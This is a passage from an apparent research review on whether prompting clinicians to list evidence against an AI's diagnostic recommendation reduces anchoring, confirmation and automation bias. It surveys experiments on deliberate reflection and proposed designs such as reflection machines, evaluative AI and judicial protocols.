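The question reduced the influence of the suggested price by two thirds, although the experts had already heard the price. In earlier research that Mussweiler and colleagues cite, neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning about anchoring had reduced the effect. They suggest that a warning is hard to use because people can't correct for the anchor without knowing how far it has moved them. People can list reasons against a price without knowing this.

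However, the experimenter had mentioned a friend who disagreed with the price. The experts may have given the friend's opinion some weight, as they might any advice, which could account for part of the change.

A second study avoided this problem. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events, including the re-election of the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Before each estimate, they said whether the chance was higher or lower than a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

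Listing arguments for an event raised the students' estimates and listing arguments against it lowered them, whichever random figure they had seen. But the figure influenced the students who listed arguments about as much as those who didn't. Arguing against a high figure therefore seems to leave its influence in place and add a second one in the opposite direction, which partly offsets the first.

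This helps if the AI recommendation is wrong, but if it's right, the second influence moves the clinician away from the truth. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that people who correct for an influence that doesn't exist may distort an accurate judgement.

More encouragingly, the experts in the car study gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the price of 5,000 marks but only 1.33 against 2,800, which was much closer to their own average estimate of about 3,000. If clinicians also find fewer arguments against a correct recommendation than against a wrong one, the prompt will change their judgement less when the AI is right.

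### Why a question might bring other facts to mind

Mussweiler and colleagues explain these results with a theory called selective accessibility. When people compare something with a suggested value, they test whether the value could be correct, and so they recall facts that fit it. Someone who has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of a Mercedes or a BMW. The person still has those expensive cars in mind when estimating the average price, so the estimate comes out too high. Asking for reasons against the figure makes the person think of cheaper cars as well.

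Applied to diagnosis, the theory implies that a doctor who reads "irritable bowel syndrome" on the screen will think of the patient's stress and bloating. A counterevidence prompt would remind the doctor to consider weight loss and anaemia too.

But later tests have not supported the theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran four experiments using an established test for this mechanism and a fifth using a different method. None produced evidence for the mechanism, although anchoring itself was robust. They also concluded that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis. This weakens the evidence for the theory, but it also means that failing such a test doesn't prove the theory wrong.

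An older explanation, that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate too little, is also in dispute. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports "no evidence for unidirectional adjustment from anchors" in its subtitle. The car experts' estimates moved whatever the explanation, but without an established mechanism it's hard to predict whether the question would work equally well for a diagnosis, which is a choice between diseases rather than a point on a scale.

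### Does each bias need its own remedy?

Martínez and Martínez think a remedy should match the bias it is meant to correct. Teaching clinicians to resist arbitrary first cues will achieve little if their main problem is that they order only tests that could confirm their suspicion. If the problem is simple anchoring on a first cue, a long reflection exercise may be unnecessary, and even harmful when time is short.

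To separate the two biases, they propose an experiment that varies the cue and when physicians form their hypotheses. Some physicians would receive a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a suggested diagnosis. Within each group, some would list possible diagnoses before the cue and some after it. Because the number 47 suggests no disease, any effect it had would be pure anchoring.

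Martínez and Martínez also note that an anchor can be helpful. A doctor who starts from each disease's prevalence has a sound first estimate, which corresponds to the prior odds in Bayes' rule. The aim should therefore be to correct misleading anchors without making clinicians ignore useful ones.

Martínez and Martínez list considering the opposite as a remedy for confirmation bias, but in the car study it also reduced anchoring, so the proposed division of remedies is not clear-cut. Selective accessibility, if correct, easily explains this result. Anchoring would also involve a one-sided search of memory for facts that fit the anchor, so the two biases would share a cause and one remedy could work on both. If the theory is wrong, as it may be given the failed tests, the biases could have separate causes and the same question might help with each for a different reason. Either way, the car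 study is a reason not to dismiss the prompt as useless against anchoring.

Even so, a prompt that appears after the recommendation can address only part of the problem. It can change which questions the clinician asks next, which tests they order and how they weigh the results. It may also reduce the recommendation's influence on their estimate, as it did for the car experts. But if the clinician hadn't reached a diagnosis before seeing the recommendation, the prompt can't make the AI's agreement an independent second opinion.

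### When looking for reasons makes people more certain

Asking for contrary reasons can also strengthen the belief it is meant to test. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) showed this in *When Debiasing Backfires* with hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that it was likely all along.

In two experiments, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had won, and a control group learned nothing about the outcome. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the reported outcome would have seemed if they hadn't known it. Some first had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

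| What the students knew and did | Estimated chance of the winning side |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the outcome (estimated one side's chance) | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

The students who had to find ten alternatives came up with nearly nine on average, yet they considered the actual outcome more inevitable than students who had listed none. Sanna and colleagues think this happened because the task was hard, and the students apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. The harder they found the task, the more likely they thought the actual outcome had been, with a correlation of 0.78.

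Two related papers support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternative outcomes rated the known outcome as more likely, which suggests that the feeling of effort alone can increase the bias. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed.

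Difficulty in arguing against a judgement can be a reason to trust it. The car experts had trouble arguing against 2,800 marks because it was a reasonable price. If an experienced doctor looks hard for evidence against a diagnosis and finds none, that is some reason to believe the diagnosis. But this holds only if the doctor would probably have found such evidence had it existed. A junior doctor may think of nothing because they know little about the disease, and almost anyone would struggle to list ten reasons against a diagnosis, whether it is right or wrong.

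These results suggest that a prompt should ask for one or two contrary reasons. Where asking for contrary reasons helped, people typically produced between one and three, and the clearest failures came from asking for ten or more. But a small number doesn't guarantee success. Students who listed two alternatives were not significantly less biased than those who listed none, and some of Koriat's volunteers struggled to find even one contrary reason. None of these experiments involved diagnosing patients, so the best number for clinicians could be different.

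Bayes' rule also supports asking for the strongest reason rather than for many. If findings are independent within each disease, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten weak findings, each with a ratio of 0.8, would together multiply the odds of the suggested diagnosis by about 0.11. A single finding with a ratio of 0.1 would lower the odds slightly more, and the clinician would need to think of only one thing to look for.

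## Does listing contrary findings improve diagnosis without AI?

Medical researchers asked doctors and medical students to write down the evidence against their own diagnoses years before chatbots could suggest such evidence. These experiments are closer to a counterevidence prompt than the ones about used cars or general-knowledge questions because participants made diagnoses, though only from written cases or photographs. Residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, usually improved. Medical students improved in one study and got slightly worse in another.

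### How deliberate reflection works

Most of these experiments used a procedure called deliberate reflection. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe its steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings that this disease should have produced but that the patient doesn't have.
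5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a third diagnosis.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

For example, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe a patient with poorly controlled diabetes and a painful, warm, red leg. This looks like cellulitis, a skin infection. But if the patient has also had recent surgery and takes oral contraceptives, a clot in a deep vein becomes a serious possibility. With a few invented details added, the doctor's notes on these two diagnoses might look like this:

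| | Cellulitis | Deep vein clot |
|---|---|---|
| For | Painful, warm, red leg; diabetes | Painful, warm, red leg; recent surgery; oral contraceptives |
| Against | Swelling far beyond the red area | Nothing so far |
| Expected but absent | Fever, a break in the skin | Nothing so far |

Like the cough in the influenza example, the painful, warm, red leg fits both diagnoses. A doctor who listed only the evidence for cellulitis would probably not notice this.

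A counterevidence prompt uses steps 3 and 4 and the beginning of step 5. It leaves out the supporting findings, the full analysis of each alternative and the ranking. This makes it much quicker, but a successful trial of the whole procedure doesn't show that the prompt would work. Deliberate reflection also starts from the clinician's own diagnosis, whereas a clinician using AI may see its recommendation before making a diagnosis.

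### Residents who reconsidered their first diagnosis

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether reflection counters availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. They recruited 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases without analysing them in detail. Four of these resembled cases they had just seen but had a different correct diagnosis. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four again using reflection.

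| Average score (maximum 4) | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the earlier ones | 1.42 | 2.19 |
| Cases like the earlier ones | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| The same similar cases, after reflection | 2.31 | 2.03 |

The second-year residents showed the expected bias. They diagnosed cases that resembled earlier ones less accurately than other cases, and gave the misleading earlier diagnosis twice as often. Reflection restored most of the lost accuracy.

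The first-year residents did better on the similar cases, so they had no such bias to correct, yet reflection raised their score as well. Reflection may therefore help doctors notice what they missed, whatever the reason. But both groups may have improved just from seeing the cases twice, because no group diagnosed them a second time without reflecting.

*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014) used a similar design, with a Wikipedia article as the source of bias. Thirty-eight residents read about a disease and, six hours later, diagnosed cases in what seemed to be an unrelated study. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled the disease they had read about, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they hadn't read about. They then used reflection to reconsider the misleading cases.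 Later reviewers count this experiment among the method's successes, but here too the residents were seeing the cases for a second time when they reflected.

Hartigan and colleagues raise the related possibility that reflection helps only because it gives residents more time. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because telling doctors to slow down has shown little benefit. In one experiment they cite, residents given this instruction spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. Still, reading a case slowly once is different from returning to it after committing to an answer.

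*Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which 42 residents in Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some simple and some complex. Reflection improved their diagnoses of the complex cases but made no difference to the simple ones. This may be because doctors usually get simple cases right at first sight, which leaves little for reflection to correct. Looking for contrary evidence also didn't seem to lead these residents to abandon obvious diagnoses, which is mildly reassuring.

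### Better diagnoses, but no better sense of when they are wrong

Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, tried the method on photographs of skin conditions. Sixty-one final-year medical students in Brazil had 30 seconds per photograph to give a diagnosis and rate their confidence. For the next three and a half minutes, 33 students listed visual features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other 28 searched for medical terms in a crossword. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

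The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right and the others 38.4%. About half of this gap existed at the start, when the groups scored 46.0% and 40.5%. The reflecting students gained 3.8 points and the others lost 2.1, so the benefit was about 6 points, or less than one photograph in the set of 12. The researchers also assigned whole teaching groups alternately to the two conditions instead of randomising individual students, so students in the two conditions may have differed in other ways.

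Reflection didn't significantly change the students' confidence or calibration. Those who reflected were overconfident by about 15 percentage points, and those who did the crossword by about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Koriat and colleagues, by contrast, writing down one contrary reason improved calibration.

Overconfidence was worst on the six photographs that students found hardest. On these, the students who reflected were right 23% of the time but 59% confident. They had not realized how little they knew about these conditions, even after listing features against their diagnoses. On the six easiest photographs, they were right 77% of the time and slightly underconfident.

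### Students who found the right diagnosis and rejected it

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit. They randomly assigned 186 students to three groups and gave them four written cases, including appendicitis and colon cancer. The control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups filled in a reflection table with evidence for and against each diagnosis. One of these groups was asked for two alternative diagnoses and the other for six.

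| | Control | Two alternatives | Six alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 47% | 49% | 45% |
| Final diagnosis right | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere in the answer | 47% | 70% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant, and the study's size is probably not the reason. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the effect of reflecting between a loss of 13 percentage points and a gain of 2. The study is therefore evidence against any substantial benefit for students like these.

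Students who could write down three or seven diagnoses had more chances to include the right one than students who could write down only one, so the difference in the bottom row of the table doesn't by itself show that reflection helped. In about three cases out of ten, students who reflected wrote down the right diagnosis but chose another. They could think of the correct diagnosis but didn't recognise that it fitted the patient better than the one they chose.

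Students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Lambe and colleagues counted 70 changes, of which 30 corrected a wrong diagnosis and 40 replaced a right one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but reflection didn't help these students tell which of their diagnoses needed changing.

The researchers also tested whether asking for many alternatives would backfire, as it did when Sanna and colleagues asked students for ten. Confidence hardly changed in either group. But students who had to find six alternatives produced only three on average, so they may not have found the task hard enough to be misled by its difficulty.

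Lambe and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from those of earlier studies. Students may reason step by step even when asked for a first impression, because they haven't seen enough patients to recognise diseases at a glance. If so, the control group was already doing some of the reasoning that the reflection table required. The other possible reason is that the cases, though hard, were not complex in structure, as none of the patients had a second disease.

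### Teaching the habit in advance

If clinicians could learn to look for contrary evidence by themselves, hospitals wouldn't need to build a question into their software. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this kind of training in a 90-minute seminar at McMaster University in Canada. The seminar taught 145 senior medical students to notice and counteract availability bias and "search satisficing", in which a doctor stops looking after finding one diagnosis and so misses a second. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead.

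More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam that included six test cases. In two cases, the patient had a second problem, such as a dislocated finger joint as well as a broken hand bone. Among the trained students, 52% looked for the second problem, compared with 48% of the others. Two other cases had an uncommon diagnosis, such as pericarditis (inflammation around the heart), that was easy to mistake for a common one, such as a heart attack. In both groups, 45% of students identified the uncommon diagnosis.

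The last two cases had no second problem to find, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one anyway. Students in both groups readily suspected a second problem but couldn't tell when there was one, since they were at least as likely to name a second diagnosis in these cases as in the cases that had one.

This study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Sherbino and colleagues didn't randomise the students, and they calculated that they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 20 percentage points. But in *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error* (2011), Sherbino, Yip and colleagues had already found that students applied and retained such training poorly. They tested most of the 56 students in that earlier study immediately after the seminar, so forgetting can't be the only explanation.

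Attempts to teach deliberate reflection have had mixed results. Kuhn and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, doctors who studied examples of experts reflecting on cases didn't learn the procedure. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection*, students who had learned it later recalled more of the findings relevant to an alternative diagnosis than a control group did. This suggests that training can make students pay more attention to alternative diagnoses, though students in Lambe's study didn't always choose the correct diagnosis even when they had considered it.

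Training has a poor record, with at least one clear exception. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them, then made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The cases tested for specific errors in diagnosing one condition, and avoiding those errors may be easier to teach than a general habit of self-criticism.

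### Why it works for some clinicians and cases

Prompting clinicians while they work on a case has a better record than teaching them about bias beforehand. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies and could pool results only for reflection. Guided reflection had an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If this is in standard deviations, as is usual, it would equal a gain of nearly 10 percentage points on Lambe's cases. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) analysed 26 studies of tools that clinicians could use at work and estimated that the tools improve accuracy slightly.

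Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis*, a narrative review, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about most current methods of reducing bias. Wark, Drovandi and colleagues (2025), in *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, consider clinical reasoning courses more broadly. They recommend small-group activities such as online modules for younger students, then workshops and educational games, but also call for standardised measures and longer follow-up.

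These reviews are not fully independent of the experiments. Norman was an author of both Sherbino studies. An earlier review by Lambe and other colleagues rated guided reflection the most consistently successful method based on five studies, and Mamede was an author of four of them. Prakash and colleagues searched only for studies published up to 2016, so their average doesn't include Lambe's null result. The true benefit could well be smaller than 0.38.

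Timing can't explain everything either, because Lambe's students reflected on the cases they were diagnosing and still didn't improve. The content of the instructions may also matter. Mamede and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, found the largest benefits when physicians had specific instructions that made them consider evidence from the case, and contradictory results for other kinds of reflection. But Lambe's students also had to consider evidence from the case when they filled in their reflection table.

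The most plausible remaining explanation for why Lambe's students failed where the residents had succeeded is that the students knew less. People can recognize a finding as evidence against a diagnosis only if they know that it doesn't fit. Hartigan and colleagues note that residents and practising physicians have benefited from reflection while students have not, and suggest that reflection may require some background knowledge. The Brazilian students are an exception, but their improvement was small, and even after reflecting they diagnosed fewer than a quarter of the hardest photographs correctly.

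*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes an experiment that offers more direct support. Researchers taught physicians which features distinguish similar-looking diseases, and the physicians became resistant to bias. They had learned what to look for, whereas a student taught about availability bias doesn't learn from that lesson how pericarditis differs from a heart attack on an electrocardiogram.

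Clinicians' knowledge may also help explain the conflicting results on difficulty. Reflection can't help when a clinician has already diagnosed a simple case correctly, or when a case is so far beyond their knowledge that no finding looks out of place. It should help most when their first answer is wrong but they know enough to see why. The same case could therefore be too easy for a specialist and too hard for a student. No trial described here compared novices and experts on cases matched to their knowledge, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

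The case must also contain something that contradicts the wrong diagnosis. Mamede and colleagues ensured this in Rotterdam by using cases that resembled an earlier disease but had a different correct diagnosis, so a resident who reread the text had a good chance of finding the discrepancy. Real patients don't come with a complete list of findings. The doctor trying to explain the swollen leg has to ask about surgery before it can count as evidence, and none of these experiments tested whether reflection makes doctors ask such questions.

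## How should the question be worded, timed and answered?

In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) describe a 40-year-old man with more than a year of back pain. A decision tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and his surgeon sent him to a pain programme that combined physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted. Then a physiotherapist on the programme suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that can press on the nerves. An MRI scan confirmed it, and the man had no symptoms three months after an operation. The clues had been in his history from the start. The pain spread to both legs after he walked 500 metres and went away with rest, and walking downhill was worse than uphill.

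A counterevidence prompt is meant to catch this kind of mistake, even though the tool had recommended a treatment rather than a diagnosis. Whether it would have caught this one would have depended on what the question said, when it appeared and how the surgeon had to answer it. Researchers have proposed many questions but tested few, so most advice on these choices comes from related experiments or from reasoning.

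### General and specific questions

The simplest wording is "What speaks against this recommendation?" It suits every patient, and the software can show it without knowing anything about the case. But a busy surgeon can answer "nothing much" without looking at the history again.

The question "Which finding here is unexpected in this diagnosis?" is harder to dismiss, because answering it properly means going through the findings one by one. A designer could ask something more specific, such as "Why would this man's pain be worse when he walks downhill?" That question might well have led the surgeon to stenosis, but only someone who already suspected stenosis would have thought to ask it.

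A question that specific gives the clinician a hint, which can be wrong. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* that a leading question could steer someone towards a bad decision. They advise designers to write the questions with medical experts rather than leave this to a language model. "Which finding here is unexpected?" avoids most of this risk because it guides the clinician's search without suggesting an answer.

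Fischer and colleagues sort useful questions into ten types. Some concern the patient, such as whether the information is complete or what the alternatives are. Others concern the AI, such as whether the people in its training data resembled this patient. This matters in heart disease, where systems trained mostly on men often misdiagnose women. The question could be worded, "Is this patient unlike the people this system learned from?" The answer may be a good reason to trust the recommendation less, but it doesn't suggest what else the patient might have.

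One of their sample questions, "Does diagnosis Y follow from symptom x?", could mislead clinicians. It comes from an experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people judged the logic of an explanation more accurately when it was phrased as a question, such as "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" In diagnosis, the answer is almost always no, whether the AI is right or wrong, because hardly any symptom proves a disease. The question therefore doesn't help clinicians tell when the AI is wrong. "Is this headache more likely with flu than with a migraine?" is a better question, because answering it requires the comparison in the likelihood ratio.

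The wording should also allow for the AI's recommendation being correct. "Which finding is unexpected?" implies that there is one, and a clinician who has to name a finding may start to doubt a sound diagnosis because of a trivial detail. Adding "if any" solves this but makes it easy to answer "none" without looking. Following up with "What did you check?" would make that a little harder.

### Present findings and missing tests

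Haselager and colleagues propose a "reflection machine", an additional system that questions the clinician about a decision instead of recommending one. Its questions would draw on three things: the weakest evidence for the decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. For the man with back pain, they might read:

- "Which of your reasons for the pain programme is the weakest?"
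- "Which symptom fits a condition that surgery could treat?"
- "Which test that he hasn't had could change this decision?"

The first question is the least useful for finding counterevidence because a weak reason for a decision is not a reason against it. The surgeon could discard the weak reason without changing the decision. The second question might have drawn attention to the leg pain, and the third to the MRI scan.

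Clinicians can quickly answer questions about present findings from the record, but these questions can't reveal anything the record leaves out. One expert whom Fischer and colleagues consulted said it's difficult to generate questions about information that isn't in the data. The researchers suggest falling back on a fixed question about a factor that doctors know is important but the system doesn't record.

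Questions about missing tests can fill the gap, but there is nearly always another test to order, so "What other tests could you do?" invites a long list. Asking "Which result would change what you do next?" narrows the list by excluding any test that would lead to the same treatment whether it came back positive or negative. The test can also be a brief examination or a question to the patient. Asking the man whether leaning forward eased the pain would have cost nothing.

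### Writing an answer or choosing one

A free-text box makes clinicians come up with the contrary evidence themselves. This takes time, and people who don't know much about the disease may have nothing to write. A list is faster and helps those who would recognise a warning sign but not remember it. For the woman with suspected irritable bowel syndrome, the screen might show:

| Would make this diagnosis less likely | Present | Absent | Not checked |
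|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| Blood in the stool | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| Anaemia | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| Something else: ______ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |

The "not checked" column is important because a doctor who hadn't asked about weight loss would probably tick "absent" if the only choices were "present" and "absent". However, somebody has to write the list for every diagnosis, and clinicians may assume that anything missing from it doesn't matter. Showing the empty box first and the list afterwards can reduce this risk.

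Free text may also work better when it resembles something clinicians already write. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with a language model. The first seven, who could use the model as they liked, mostly looked things up and tended to scan the output for one detail that confirmed their view, then move on. The other five had to write a note to a specialist for some of the tasks and give the model that note as its instructions. They engaged with the model more deeply. This was a small interview study with different people in each phase, and it doesn't show that the notes led to better decisions. Still, "Write one line to a colleague about what worries you in this diagnosis" seems more likely to get a thoughtful answer than a box labelled "Contrary evidence".

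### Before the AI answers, after it, or only on disagreement

Haselager and colleagues leave open when the questions should appear. Whatever the timing, the questions can influence some errors but will come too late for others or miss them altogether.

| When the question appears | Sample wording | Errors it can still affect | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | "What do you think this is, and what finding would change your mind?" | Anchoring on the AI; false confirmation | One-sided checking after the AI's answer |
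| After the answer, before acceptance | "Which finding here, if any, is unexpected in this diagnosis?" | Confirmation bias; automation bias; anchoring, in part | The first impression the AI has already made |
| Only when clinician and AI disagree | "Which finding would tell your diagnosis and the AI's apart?" | Automation bias; rejection of correct advice | False confirmation |

A question asked before the AI gives its recommendation lets the clinician form an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced, though strictly speaking it isn't a counterevidence prompt, because there is nothing yet to argue against. If the clinician also keeps that opinion out of what the AI receives, later agreement is much better evidence than the AI repeating the clinician's opinion would be. Clinicians who write down in advance which finding would change their mind will also have a harder time explaining it away.

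Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect clinicians from being misled by it. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists who had read the images first still gave up about a third of their correct readings when the AI contradicted them. Delaying the AI's answer also has a drawback, because early suggestions can make physicians more accurate as well as more deferential. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions had little benefit once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Early advice has more influence, so whether it helps depends on how often it is right.

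A question asked after the AI's recommendation can affect how clinicians check it, but designers need to consider whether the question makes accepting or overriding the recommendation harder. Some clinical software asks for a reason only when the user overrides a recommendation. This can be sensible when the recommendation is a reliable safety rule, and *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) mentions prompts of this kind that reduced inappropriate prescribing. But when the recommendation is a diagnosis that could be wrong, these prompts make accepting it easier than overriding it. In the paper's own simulation, an extra confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's assessments by 23%. This is weak evidence about real clinicians, because the simulation used a program in place of real psychologists, and one of the program's rules turned unlikely overrides into acceptances. A counterevidence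 prompt instead makes accepting the recommendation take more effort.

Asking the question only when the clinician and the AI disagree saves the most time. In the skin-cancer data from Wies and colleagues, the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's in 505 of 1,508 readings, so the question would have appeared about a third of the time. But it would never have appeared in the 150 readings where both were wrong, which made up about one in seven of the 1,003 readings where they agreed. If interrupting every agreement would take too much time, a designer could still show the question when the diagnosis would be dangerous to miss, or on a random sample of cases.

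### Who looks for the evidence

A reflection machine asks a question and leaves the physician to work out the answer. It selects the question using the patient's data, the recommendation and, optionally, information about the physician, such as how long they usually take to decide. Haselager and colleagues want to know whether this would reduce over-reliance, whether decisions would become more accurate without taking too long, and whether physicians would tolerate it.

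The early user tests come from bachelor theses at Radboud University in the Netherlands, where the idea was called a "falsification machine". Alhashime (2021), in *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making*, found that users seemed to prefer a decision aid with such questions and appeared to gain control. The sample was small, and Alhashime advised further research. Van Eerdt (2021), in *Falsification machines in medical decision making*, tested in an experiment with students whether the questions increased their sense of agency, the feeling that a decision is one's own. Preference and a feeling of control affect whether people will use a system, but they don't show that a diagnosis is correct.

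Fischer and colleagues haven't tested how their ten types of question affect decisions either. They showed the question types to an orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher, who thought such questions could help physicians re-evaluate their first assumptions. The two also said the questions should help and not irritate, and the surgeon suggested adding a brief explanation of why each one is worth considering.

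In 2023, Miller proposed an alternative called "evaluative AI", in which the system gives no recommendation. The clinician names a possible diagnosis, and the system displays the evidence for and against it. The clinician can then name another and compare the two.

To build such a display, the system needs a number for how strongly each finding counts. Researchers have used the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

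$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log_{10} \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here $h$ is the diagnosis the clinician has named and $e$ is a finding. A positive score supports the diagnosis, a negative score counts against it, and zero means the finding makes no difference. In the earlier influenza example, with Covid-19 as the only alternative, loss of smell had a likelihood ratio of 0.1, so its score for influenza is log₁₀(0.1) = −1.

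Because the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply, the system can add up their scores. It can also show each finding as a bar, pointing one way for evidence in favour and the other way for evidence against. Bars or plain words would probably suit clinicians better than the scores, since clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked probabilistic language.

The formula compares the diagnosis with everything else the patient might have, which can hide a dangerous alternative. Suppose that 99% of patients without influenza have a cold and 1% have meningitis, and that fever occurs in 90% of influenza cases, 90% of meningitis cases and 10% of colds. Fever then occurs in 10.8% of patients without influenza, so its score for influenza is log₁₀(0.90/0.108), or +0.92. The display would show strong support for influenza, although fever doesn't distinguish it from meningitis.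 A clinician worried about meningitis would need to compare the two diseases directly.

Evaluative AI removes the recommendation that might anchor the clinician, but the clinician's own first idea remains. A surgeon who never thinks of stenosis won't ask to see the evidence for it. The display could still help by showing that the leg pain doesn't fit the diagnosis the surgeon named, if the surgeon reads both sides. Fischer and colleagues mention one study in which showing evidence for and against a decision did little for diagnostic accuracy, though physicians felt more confident.

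### Two diagnoses argued side by side

"Judicial" designs give the clinician two competing diagnoses, each with an argument in its favour. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe two versions: in "Alternative", a single system presents both diagnoses, and in "Antagonist", two systems each argue for one. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, expects this difference to matter because clinicians may think a system that contradicts itself is unreliable, whereas two systems that disagree resemble two experts.

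Fregosi also expects clinicians to be more accurate with a single recommendation than with two competing ones. The main purpose of the judicial designs is to keep clinicians responsible for their decisions and aware that the decisions are theirs. Fregosi and colleagues wrote a 22-item questionnaire to measure this, with statements such as "I felt free to make my own choice even when the system offered suggestions."

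In their planned comparison, clinicians and medical students diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation and then five with one of the judicial versions. The judicial cases always come second, so practice or fatigue could explain a difference, as the researchers acknowledge. In a pilot for the project, 16 spine surgeons and radiologists examined 18 X-rays for broken vertebrae. They recorded their own diagnosis, then saw two heat maps, one supporting a fracture and the other no fracture, and could change their answer.

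Two arguments are enough when the question is whether a bone is fractured, but most diagnostic problems have more than two possible answers. In Fregosi's plan for the written cases, participants choose between two diagnoses, one of which is always correct, but no real system could guarantee that the correct diagnosis is one of the two it offers.

The arguments are also "perorative", meaning they are written to persuade and not necessarily to state facts, which could make a weak case look as good as a strong one. A system designed to argue for the other diagnosis will always produce an argument, whereas a clinician answering a counterevidence prompt can report finding no counterevidence. A weight-of-evidence display would at least show when the evidence against a diagnosis is slight.

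### Naming alternatives is not the same as giving evidence against the first

Many AI systems already offer several diagnoses, which might seem to make a counterevidence prompt unnecessary. Spitzer and colleagues tested this format with 101 radiologists in the United States, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

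| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first answer was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave the AI's first answer when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the AI's first answer when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

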